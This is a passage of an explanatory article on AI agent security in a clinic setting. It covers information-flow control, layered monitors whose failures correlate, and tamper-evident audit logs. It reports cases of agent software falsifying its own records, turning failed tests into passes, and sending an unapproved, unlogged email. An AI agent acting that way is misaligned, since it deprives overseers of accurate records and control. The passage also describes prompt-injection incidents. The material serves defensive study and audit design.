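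This separation makes the system less convenient and is easy to get wrong. Splitting the work between two agents helps little if the agent that reads the letters can pass free text to the one that sends email. The operator also has to recognise every channel through which data can leave. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a routine update to a DNS record, part of the internet's public address directory, that would publish a server's password. Separation also does little to prevent ordinary mistakes, since an agent that never reads a stranger's text can still email the wrong doctor.

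A broker program limits what the agent can collect. It sits between the agent and the database, and the agent has no database password and can't write its own queries. The agent can only call functions that the broker offers, such as one that returns the dates and diagnoses of a named patient's last three visits. The broker takes the nurse's identity from her login, not from anything the model writes, and checks that the patient is in her care. Without these safeguards, the broker would be another confused deputy. A broker would have prevented much of the over-collection in *PrivacyPeek*, where agents could request all fields when a few would do. The drawback is that somebody has to write a function for each kind of request.

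A broker can also limit what people learn from many permitted answers together, as when two average salaries reveal a third person's pay. One method is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to every answer. Let $M$ be the program that answers, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of the database that differ only in one person's data. For every set of possible answers $S$, the program must satisfy

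$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means one person's data barely changes the probability of any answer. When the program answers several questions, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. The broker can set a total, called a *privacy budget*, subtract each answer's $\varepsilon$ from it, and refuse further questions once it reaches zero. Without the budget, somebody could ask the same question many times and average out the noise.

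Suppose the broker has a budget of 1 and uses 0.5 for each average, and salaries lie between 0 and 100,000. Changing one salary can change a team's total pay by at most 100,000, so the standard method adds noise of about 100,000 / 0.5 = 200,000 to the total. Anyone who subtracts one total from the other to find the manager's salary will typically be wrong by a few hundred thousand. But the average for her team of twelve will also be off by about 17,000, which makes it useless. For a company of a thousand people, the average would be off by only about 200.

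Everyone who asks has to share the same budget, because colleagues can compare answers. The budget suits statistics about large groups, but it doesn't help protect the clinic's summary, whose purpose is to reveal one patient's data to the right doctor.

### What good prevention leaves

All of these systems depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who is allowed to read it, although somebody may have shared it more widely. If a receptionist files a note under the wrong patient, its label will list the wrong family doctor as a permitted reader, and the check will pass.

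The policies can also be too loose. Kravchenko and colleagues configured FIDES in two ways for their corporate scenarios, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. They explain that these policies lacked some rules the scenarios needed, such as exact recipients or the required order of steps. They were configuring a competing system, so this is weak evidence about FIDES itself. But it shows that the same mechanism can stop every attack in one test and miss up to about a third in another.

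Harm can also happen within a permitted flow. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that hidden text in an email could make the isolated model return an empty summary. At the clinic, a summary might leave out an allergy and still go from the right notes to the right doctor. This can happen without an attacker, because information-flow control cannot rule out a model's own errors and misreadings, as Kolluri and colleagues note. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that authorised actions that are harmless alone can do harm in combination. A nurse who, out of curiosity, uses the assistant to read about a neighbour in her care also breaks no rule about labels.

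Finally, some actions fall outside the interface that the software checks. Garby and colleagues write that a guarantee "holds only where the tracking reaches". They found that ordinary retry code around CaMeL's interpreter was not tracked and could gradually reveal a secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt, manipulated output and side channels as further gaps. By design, FIDES does not cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if an assistant emails a specialist clinic only after a positive test, even an empty email reveals the result.

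Advocates of information-flow control can accept these limits and still prefer a guarantee to a detector that works most of the time. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attackers defeated one combination of probabilistic defences every time, and twelve other defences with similar ease. Attackers can also keep trying. If a detector catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A rule against sending notes to unlisted readers blocks every such attempt, however many there are.

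This is a good reason not to use a detector in place of a rule that the organisation could enforce. It is a much weaker argument in the case of the missing allergy, because no rule about who may read the notes would catch it. The guarantee also depends on the labels, the policies and the code that enforces them, and in the Copilot incident the code failed. Kravchenko and colleagues saw no successful attack on their own system, but they warn that misconfiguration can create false assurance. They recommend that operators audit the approvals and use APPA as one layer of defence in depth.

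## When does a second layer add protection, and when does it not?

A monitor behind a permission check helps only if it notices some of the wrongful accesses that the check lets through. Suppose the check and the monitor each miss one wrongful access in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, point out that multiplying the two rates, which gives one joint miss in a million, is right only if the two fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. They write that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". The rate of joint misses could be as low as zero, if the safeguards' weaknesses don't overlap, or as high as one in 1,000, if they have the same weakness and the monitor adds nothing.

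### Why the miss rates don't simply multiply

The result depends on how each safeguard performs on each type of wrongful access. Let $p(x)$ be the share of wrongful accesses that are of type $x$, and let $t_1(x)$ and $t_2(x)$ be the two miss rates on that type. If the misses are independent within each type, the joint miss rate (the share of wrongful accesses that both safeguards miss) is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t_1(x)\,t_2(x) = \bar t_1\,\bar t_2 + \operatorname{cov}(t_1, t_2).$$

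The first term on the right is the result of simply multiplying the two average miss rates. The second term is the covariance of the miss rates across types. It is positive if both safeguards often miss the same types, and negative if each does well on the types where the other does badly.

For example, suppose 1% of wrongful accesses are hard to recognise, and each safeguard misses a tenth of those and nothing else. Each then misses one wrongful access in 1,000 overall. But both miss the same access with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. This happens even if the two safeguards share no parts, because the same accesses are hard for both.

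Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for software in 1985, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains their model. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the teams worked independently, but that some inputs were harder to program for than others. If $t(x)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$, two versions fail together with probability $\bar t^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(t)$. A variance can't be negative, so unless every input is equally hard, the versions fail together more often than you would get by multiplying their individual failure rates. In one worked example with five possible inputs, a single version fails 5.8 times in 1,000 and a pair fails together 3.7 times in 1,000, whereas multiplying the individual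 rates would give about 1 in 30,000.

Physical equipment behaves the same way. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If the first pump fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on all pumps of that type, so the second is more likely than usual to fail too.

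In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that come from deliberately different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other, so the covariance can be negative, and the pair can then fail together less often than independent versions would. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and they describe the one experimental example they cite as "rather a contrived one". Even when the covariance is positive, a different method usually helps if it is about as reliable as the first. If it is much less reliable, the pair may do worse than two versions from the better method.

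Security engineers may find it easier than programmers to choose safeguards with different weaknesses, because they often know roughly what evidence each one uses. Littlewood and Strigini call this *tailored diversity*, meaning that each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. They compare it to choosing backup hardware that is most reliable in a different temperature range.

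### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

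Individually, six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right result for 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher does not explain the result. For example, more than one student handled only one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line.

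The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The extra versions still helped, since Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some single programs were more reliable than some of the groups.

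*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. It varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a predicted 115. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times by itself. The worst group of three failed 419 times.

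In both experiments, every program performed the same task. A monitor can perform a different task from the permission check, so its designer has more freedom to make the two fail on different accesses.

### Two monitors with the same miss rate

Suppose that 80% of the wrongful accesses at a clinic fall outside the permissions, as when a nurse's search requests the notes of a patient she doesn't treat. The other 20% fall within them, as when she reads about a neighbour who is in her care. The clinic already has access control and can afford one of two monitors. Monitor A checks each access against the permission rules a second time. Monitor B looks for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden interest in one patient. The miss rates in this invented example are:

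| Safeguard | Outside permissions (80%) | Within permissions (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 2% | 95% | 20.6% |
| Monitor A | 5% | 90% | 22% |
| Monitor B | 25% | 10% | 22% |

The two monitors are equally good when judged alone, but they add different amounts of protection to access control. Out of 1,000 wrongful accesses, access control misses 206, of which 16 are outside the permissions and 190 are within them. Monitor A would miss about 1 of the 16 and 171 of the 190, so about 172 would get past both layers. Monitor B would miss 4 of the 16 and 19 of the 190, so only 23 would get past both.

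The joint miss rate is therefore about 17.2% with monitor A and 2.3% with monitor B. Multiplying the overall rates gives 4.5% for either pair, which is far too low for A and about twice the true figure for B. The joint rate minus this product is the covariance, which is about +0.126 with A and −0.022 with B.

These figures assume that the misses are independent within each type, which is doubtful for monitor A. If it reads the same faulty rule as the access control, it may miss all 16 of the accesses outside the permissions. Littlewood and Strigini give an upper limit that doesn't need the assumption. On any one type, two safeguards can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone. The joint miss rate is therefore at most

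$$0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 19.6\%$$

with monitor A, and at most

$$0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 3.6\%$$

with monitor B. Even in the worst case, access control and monitor B together do better than the 4.5% that independence predicts.

A monitor like A can still be useful. If its builders wrote it separately from the permission system, it should catch most accesses that slip through a fault in that system, such as the one that let Copilot summarise confidential emails. It is a poor choice for this clinic because the clinic's rules allow most of what access control misses there.

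The choice of monitor also depends on the share of wrongful accesses that fall within the permissions. Monitor A is better only if that share is below about one in 190. If it were half, about 43% of wrongful accesses would get past access control and monitor A, compared with 5% for access control and monitor B. The clinic can't assume that the share will stay the same, because a dishonest employee who learns that one kind of access goes unnoticed may do more of it.

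The calculation also counts an access as caught whether the clinic stops it or notices it the next morning. This is reasonable when a nurse has been looking up her neighbours, since the clinic can prevent further lookups, but not when an email has already gone to a stranger.

To use this reasoning, the clinic needs separate miss rates for each type of access. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2004 that the few published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only averages, which help little in choosing a pair. The clinic could stage wrongful accesses of each type and see which ones each safeguard catches.

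Such tests can support modest claims, but not a claim of one miss in a million. To be 99% confident that two safeguards together miss no more than one access in 100, the clinic would need about 460 realistic tests without a joint miss. For one in 1,000, it would need about 4,600, a figure that Littlewood and colleagues give for software. For one in a million, it would need about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, experiments can't justify the assumption that separate versions of the software fail independently.

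### What the layers of an AI system have in common

Two safeguards sometimes fail together because of a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats both. Reliability engineers often summarise the risk with a *beta factor*, the chance that when one component fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. Littlewood cites hardware data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. At those values, two safeguards that each miss one access in 1,000 would fail together on 70 to 400 accesses in a million, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent. There is no particular reason to expect the same range in AI systems, but even an occasional common cause can make joint failures much more frequent.

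In AI systems, two layers can fail together because they share an underlying model. For example, a clinic might have a language model review its assistant's tool calls before the software runs them. If the reviewer and the assistant use the same model, they may well make the same mistakes. A model that confuses two patients with the same surname when it writes an email may confuse them again when it checks the email.

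Two monitors may use different methods and still depend on the same log. If the search software doesn't log the patient number for some searches, neither monitor can detect that the assistant read the wrong patient's notes. The permission check and the monitor can also share a source of data. If the staff directory wrongly lists a nurse as treating a patient, the check will allow her to open the patient's notes, and a monitor that uses the same directory won't flag the access.

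If one administrator can change permissions and switch off alerts, a single mistake or stolen password can disable both layers. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar problem with backup servers. If each server has its own password, an attacker has to break into each one separately, but if they all run the same flawed software, breaking into all of them takes little more work than breaking into one. The clinic could have different people manage permissions and the monitor, but this would help only if neither could change the other's settings.

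No design can remove every shared cause of failure, because both safeguards have to examine the same accesses. For example, two monitors may both fall behind during a busy hour, even if they run on separate computers.

### How far AI safeguards fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) probably provides the most direct measurement for AI agents. Yang tested five safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions before they happen, using 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

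The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. But two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, when independence predicts 1.1%. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that a pair is worth:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Here $P$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The rules and the judge count as about 2 layers, while the two judges count as $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105$, or about 1.3. The second judge still halved the number of misses, but this was a much smaller reduction than its own accuracy would suggest.

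Lowering one safeguard's miss rate didn't necessarily improve the combination of safeguards. On a stricter count that treats referrals to a human as misses, adding a pack of rules cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The added rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself, but it caught two or three of the harmful actions that each group of judges had missed.

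Yang's figures probably overstate how well the rules work, because the developers had tuned them on some of the test actions and added rules after seeing others. The rules missed 52.9% of the 87 harmful actions in a separate collection, and when they were paired with a judge, the failures were only about midway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody was adapting attacks to the safeguards, either. The results support combining fixed rules with a model, but they don't show that such a pair will usually fail independently.

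It is also unclear why the judges overlap. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the overlap to some actions being harder than others, depending on the measure of difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that seven safeguards against deliberate attacks didn't fail independently either, and that shared difficulty explained much of the overlap.

Research on other tasks suggests that using a second company's model only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more with accurate models and with models that share characteristics. If this also holds for monitoring, the errors of two excellent judges may overlap more than those of two mediocre ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o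 with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The exact number may not carry over to monitoring, because forecasting is very different from spotting a wrongful access and GPT-4o is now an old model.

How an organisation combines several models also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A clinic that investigates whenever any one of its monitors raises an alert should therefore catch more than one that waits for a majority,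 but with more false alarms.

### Complacency, complexity and cost

A second layer may make people careless about the first. Digital Bond, an industrial control system security company, complained in a 2012 blog post that vendors were using defence in depth as an "excuse" not to address their most serious risks, although it agreed that their advice on adding layers was useful. The post has the same title as the NSA's paper, *Defense in Depth*. Similarly, Knight and Leveson note that some supporters of multi-version programming thought each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

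In the clinic example, suppose the clinic installs monitor B and then neglects its permissions until they miss 20% of the accesses they should stop, up from 2%. The joint miss rate rises from 2.3% to 5.9%. If the clinic abandons permissions altogether, the rate rises to 22%, slightly worse than the 20.6% it had with permissions and no monitor. The objection therefore holds for a clinic that replaces permissions with monitoring, but a clinic that becomes somewhat careless is still much better off than it was with careful permissions and no monitor. The clinic can also guard against carelessness by treating every alarm about an access outside the permissions as a fault to repair in the permission system.

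A second layer also adds complexity. Knight and Leveson point out that redundancy can make a system less reliable because there are more components to fail. How serious this is depends on what happens when the monitor fails. A monitor that reads a copy of the log can crash without interrupting the nurse's work, but if the monitor has to approve every email, a crash will interrupt that work. Either kind may also hold patient data, in which case the clinic has to secure it too.

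Keeping safeguards separate can cause mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against using several software versions in its 777 aircraft because doing so would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication was an important protection against errors in the requirements. Airbus did use different versions in the A320. A clinic faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. If the people who build the monitor never talk to those who manage permissions, they are less likely to copy each other's errors, but they may not find out which records are the most sensitive. It seems sensible for the two groups to agree on what counts as wrongful access and then work separately on how to detect it.

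The last objection is that detectors cost money to maintain and produce false alarms, and the clinic could spend the money on better permissions instead. In the example, halving the access control's miss rate for access outside the permissions, from 2% to 1%, would reduce its overall miss rate only from 20.6% to 19.8%. Adding monitor B reduces the overall rate to 2.3%, so it would be the better purchase even at many times the price. But adding monitor A as a third layer would reduce the rate only to about 1.7%, even if all three layers fail independently within each type of access.

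Prevention can also be cheaper than monitoring. The coding assistant that leaked production passwords needed only one token, and keeping that token in a separate vault would probably have cost less than any monitor.

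## What should be recorded, and where?

A monitor can only examine what the system records, so the clinic has to decide what to record before it chooses a monitor. It also has to decide which part of the system writes the records, because some parts miss many actions and others lack information about an action's purpose.

### One record for the clinic's assistant

Take the nurse's request again, with the faulty search filter that also returns another patient's note. A useful record of the email to Dr Lund might look like this:

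| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 12 May, 14:32:07; request 4471 | When did this happen, and which other records belong with it? |
| Person | Nurse 208, signed in at 14:05 | Who asked? |
| Agent | Clinic assistant, version 3.2 | Which software acted for her? |
| Credential | Token 91, granted by nurse 208, expires at 15:05 | Whose authority did the assistant use? |
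| Task | Summarise the last three visits of patient 5520 and email the family doctor | What was the access for? |
| Data touched | Notes 8812, 8840 and 8907 (patient 5520); note 8911 (patient 5571) | What did the assistant read? |
| Tool arguments | Send email; recipient Dr Lund; fingerprint of the message text | What exactly did it ask the software to do? |
| Destination | Dr Lund's practice, outside the clinic; delivered at 14:32:09 | Where did the data go? |
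| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 12, version 7: the recipient is a registered family doctor | Why did the software permit it? |

Comparing the task with the data the software touched reveals the mistake. The policy decision shows that the software still sent the email because the rule checked the recipient but not the patients. The version number matters because the clinic may have changed the rule by the time anyone looks.

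Logs often leave out tool arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a current draft standard for agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields. These include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the assistant sent an email at 14:32 but not who received it.

Missing log fields also make a monitor less accurate. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran an automatic monitor on existing agent logs, which rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. The monitor caught most attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs didn't show that somebody had approved the actions.

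Shah and Kathrotia tested their own, fuller record on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a summary that dropped one of the user's instructions. A log of tool calls alone detected 16.7% of the faults, compared with 98.3% for the full record, and neither raised a false alarm. The researchers chose faults that their record was designed to reveal, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. In a more useful test, they removed fields one group at a time. Removing the fields that trace each piece of data to its source did the most damage. Without them, the researchers could identify the step that caused the fault in only 48.3% of faulty runs, down from 98.3%.

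Such records are small and quick to write. They averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte, and writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

No single part of the clinic's system has the data for every field in the table. The login system can record who the nurse is, the notes database which notes it returned, and the mail server whether it delivered the message. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each participant write its own records and that all of them carry shared identifiers. This early draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, may change. In the clinic, the request number would be the shared identifier. Without it, a reviewer would have to match records by time, which is unreliable when several people use the assistant in the same minute.

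### Why a shared account destroys attribution

Attribution means establishing who was responsible for an action. A shared service account hides who caused each access and whether any one person's use has changed.

Suppose the assistant normally reads 300 notes a day for forty members of staff, an average of 7.5 each. One day a nurse also has it read 30 notes about her neighbours. The shared account's total rises by 10%, which could just mean a busy day. A log that counts reads for each member of staff would show her total rising fivefold, from 7.5 to 37.5.

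Sharing an account between people and an agent can also make it unclear who did what. Zhao describes an invented firm whose mail server delivered four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, although the agent's log contained only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The firm can't tell which happened, so it doesn't know whether to repair the agent, repair the log or speak to its staff.

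If the agent had its own identity, the firm could at least tell the agent's emails from its staff's. Microsoft recommends giving agents their own identities, as does Chuvakin (2025) in *AI agent security*, written for Google Cloud. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want each record to name the person or organisation the agent acted for.

The person's name also has to come from a reliable source. If the assistant fills in that field itself, a bug or a prompt injection could put the wrong name in it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that ignores any user identity the agent supplies. Each user message carries a digital signature made with that user's secret key, and the gateway attributes every tool call to the sender of the most recent verified message in the session.

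A signature shows whose key signed the message, but it doesn't prove who was using the computer. If the nurse leaves her computer unlocked and a colleague uses it, the access will be logged under her name. The clinic should ask her about the access rather than assume she made it.

### Five places to record

The clinic could record the assistant's actions at several points, and each has its own blind spots:

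| Recording point | What it records well | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's conversation | The request, the text the model read and the tool calls it proposed | Whether a tool call took effect |
| A gateway in front of the tools | The arguments and results of tool calls that pass through it | Actions that don't pass through it |
| The agent software | Tool calls, with the task and session they belong to | Actions outside its normal procedure for running tools |
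| The operating system | Files opened, programs started and network connections made | What an action meant, such as which patient it concerned |
| The data store | Which records it returned, and to which account | Why the account wanted them, and where they went next |

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, considered controls at some of these points and worked out which of 15 kinds of agent action would pass through each one. Their counts are also relevant to logging, since a component can't log an action that never reaches it.

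By this analysis, a simple gateway checks one of the 15 kinds and the agent software's own controls check five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles access to files and the network, checks 13. But the kernel provides the least context for what it records. It can record that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or user session the program was serving, and it also records programs unrelated to the agent.

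Combining controls above the kernel added detail but did not cover any more kinds of action. An operator who used a gateway as well as the agent software's own controls would know more about some of the same five kinds but still miss the other ten. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining a control in the agent software with one in the kernel, because each provides what the other lacks.

Most of these counts come from reasoning about designs, not from tests. The researchers ran 15 test actions, which covered only four of the 15 kinds of action. The results matched the analysis for the gateways and the agent software. The kernel tool they tested missed eight of the 15 actions, because a kernel tool records only the events its developers built it to watch. An organisation that buys such a tool should test it on its own agent before relying on the figure of 13. The counts also don't show whether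 a control makes good decisions about the actions it checks.

The *guardscope* analysis does not include the data store, which may be the best place for the clinic to start logging. Every request for a patient's notes, whatever its route, has to go through the notes database if that database holds the only copy. If the assistant searches a separate index made from the notes, the clinic needs a log there too.

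The database can't record what happened to the notes afterwards, so the clinic should also keep the mail server's log and use the agent software's records to connect the two. Kernel records seem more important for coding assistants, which can run their own programs, than for a clinic assistant with a few fixed tools. If an outside company runs the agent, as OpenAI did in the ShadowLeak case, the customer may have no access to several of these points and will depend on the logs the company provides.

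### A hash chain with three entries

Someone who misuses an assistant may want to change the log later. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of text. Any change to the text gives a different fingerprint, and there is no practical way to find another text with the same one.

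Suppose the clinic's log has three entries: $e_1$ records the nurse's request, $e_2$ records the four notes that the assistant read, and $e_3$ records the email. The software calculates

$$h_1 = H(e_1), \qquad h_2 = H(h_1 \,\|\, e_2), \qquad h_3 = H(h_2 \,\|\, e_3),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text. It stores each hash next to its entry.

If someone later deletes note 8911 from $e_2$, a checking program will calculate an $h_2$ that doesn't match the stored one. If they also replace the stored $h_2$, $h_3$ will no longer match. Deleting all of $e_2$ or swapping it with $e_3$ also breaks the chain.

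This protection is limited if one person controls the entire log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safeguard for AI systems that design genomes, explains that such a person could rewrite the log from any point and recalculate all the later hashes. The new chain would be consistent. Removing the last entry is also undetectable from the log alone, because $e_1$ and $e_2$ form a valid chain by themselves. An outside party therefore needs to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. If the clinic sent both to that party every hour, nobody could secretly change anything logged before the most recent report.

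A hash chain also can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to a coding agent's software and then made the software write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain correctly verified all 28 records, because nobody had changed them after the software wrote them.

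### Why the agent should not be the only witness

A log can also omit an action, and checking that log can't reveal the omission. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the assistant sends two emails, both with approval, and logs them. In the other, it sends and logs the same two emails, but also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whether a person approved every email.

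The mail server's log would show the third email if every email has to pass through that server. Zhao points out that the claim is much easier to disprove than to prove. If the clinic has a complete list of approvals, one unapproved email disproves the claim. To prove the claim, the clinic needs an independent record of every email and a matching approval for each one.

The list of approvals shouldn't come from the agent either. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had clicked to confirm an email, but the firm's authorization server had no approval for that recipient and attachment. The chat record showed only that somebody had pressed a button in the agent's own interface. Even a proper approval doesn't prove that the person understood what they were approving.

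Agent software rarely provides an independent record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records can also have gaps without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the software rejects the reply and requests another, without saving the rejected reply or recording the rejection. In one set of tests, records from 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Established products can have gaps too. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a fault that could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log to omit the name of a file Copilot had used.

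Dai and colleagues added a second log, outside the agent software, that recorded every message between the software and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the two logs. Anything that appeared only in the outside log was an omission from the agent's record, and anything that appeared only in the agent's record was an invention or alteration.

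The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers had fixed its rules before those runs. On an earlier set, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, but only one after they extended its list of exceptions. Groups of three people who read carefully and decided by majority vote recognised only 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of unaltered ones.

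The outside log needed to record actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the agent software changed failed program tests to passes before showing the results to the model, so both logs of the conversation contained the false results. The outside log had also recorded how the test program ended each time, which exposed all 11 false results.

These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, run by one group of researchers who also operated the outside log honestly. A clinic whose IT department ran both logs would have weaker evidence. But the principle doesn't depend on the exact detection rates. The clinic may also already have a second log, because its database and mail server keep records that the assistant can't edit.

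### The log as a store of sensitive data

The record of the nurse's email reveals who patient 5520's family doctor is, and a less carefully written task field might name a diagnosis. Thousands of such records would attract a thief. They would also show how the nurse spends her day, what she asks the assistant and how often she needs help. Staff who expect a manager to read these records may reasonably see them as surveillance, and may stop asking the assistant questions that would help their patients.

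These are serious objections, but they apply most strongly to logs that keep complete conversations. Reviewers can answer most questions in the earlier table with identifiers alone. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping full text in a separate store that is encrypted or restricted, with a hash of the text and a pointer to it in the main log. A reviewer can then see which notes the assistant read without seeing their contents.

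The clinic can also hide the identifiers by replacing each one with a *keyed hash*, a code calculated from the identifier and a secret key. If patient numbers have six digits, there are only a million of them, so anyone with the log could reverse an ordinary hash by hashing them all and looking for matches. With a keyed hash, only somebody who has the key can do this. The same patient or nurse always gets the same code, so a reviewer can still notice that one person has repeatedly looked up one patient.

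Dividing access to the log among different people would limit surveillance of staff. The person who reviews alerts could see codes instead of staff names, while a second person holds the key and reveals a name only for a specific suspicion. Managers who assess the nurse's performance wouldn't have access. The clinic should also record who reads the log. These limits need to be in place before the clinic collects the data, because managers may find other uses for it once it exists. Good attribution can also protect staff by showing that the assistant opened a file without being asked.

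How long to keep records is harder to settle. Deleting them early reduces the harm from a theft, but wrongful access may be discovered years later, as it was at Hawaii Pacific Health. The clinic could delete conversations after a month and keep the bare access records for several years. Deletion doesn't have to break a hash chain. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the sensitive contents of its log and can erase them while leaving the entries in place.

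### Logging duties in law

In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, requires health organisations to record *and examine* activity in systems containing electronic health information, and to regularly review records such as audit logs. Most have had to comply since April 2005. The rule doesn't mention AI assistants, but it covers any system that holds or uses this information.

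The Department of Health and Human Services plans to amend the rule but has moved the expected date of the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Clark Hill, another law firm, stresses in *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* that the existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime.

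Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security measures appropriate to the risk, and regular testing of whether they work. It doesn't mention logs, but a clinic that couldn't find out who had opened a patient's notes would have trouble showing that its security was appropriate. The clinic's log contains personal data about patients and staff, so the GDPR covers it too. The clinic needs a reason for each field it keeps and may not keep the data longer than necessary.

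The EU AI Act is more specific, but its logging requirements don't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Other articles will generally require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

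Whether the clinic's assistant counts as high-risk depends on its use. A system that decides which emergency patients to treat first is on the Annex III list, while one that only summarises notes for a nurse may not be. The technical standards are also unfinished. Zhao reports that an international standard for AI logging had reached its final draft by September 2026 and that a European one was awaiting approval. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute, so a clinic could comply with it and still be unable to establish who sent a patient's notes to the wrong doctor.

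## How are wrongful accesses picked out of the record?

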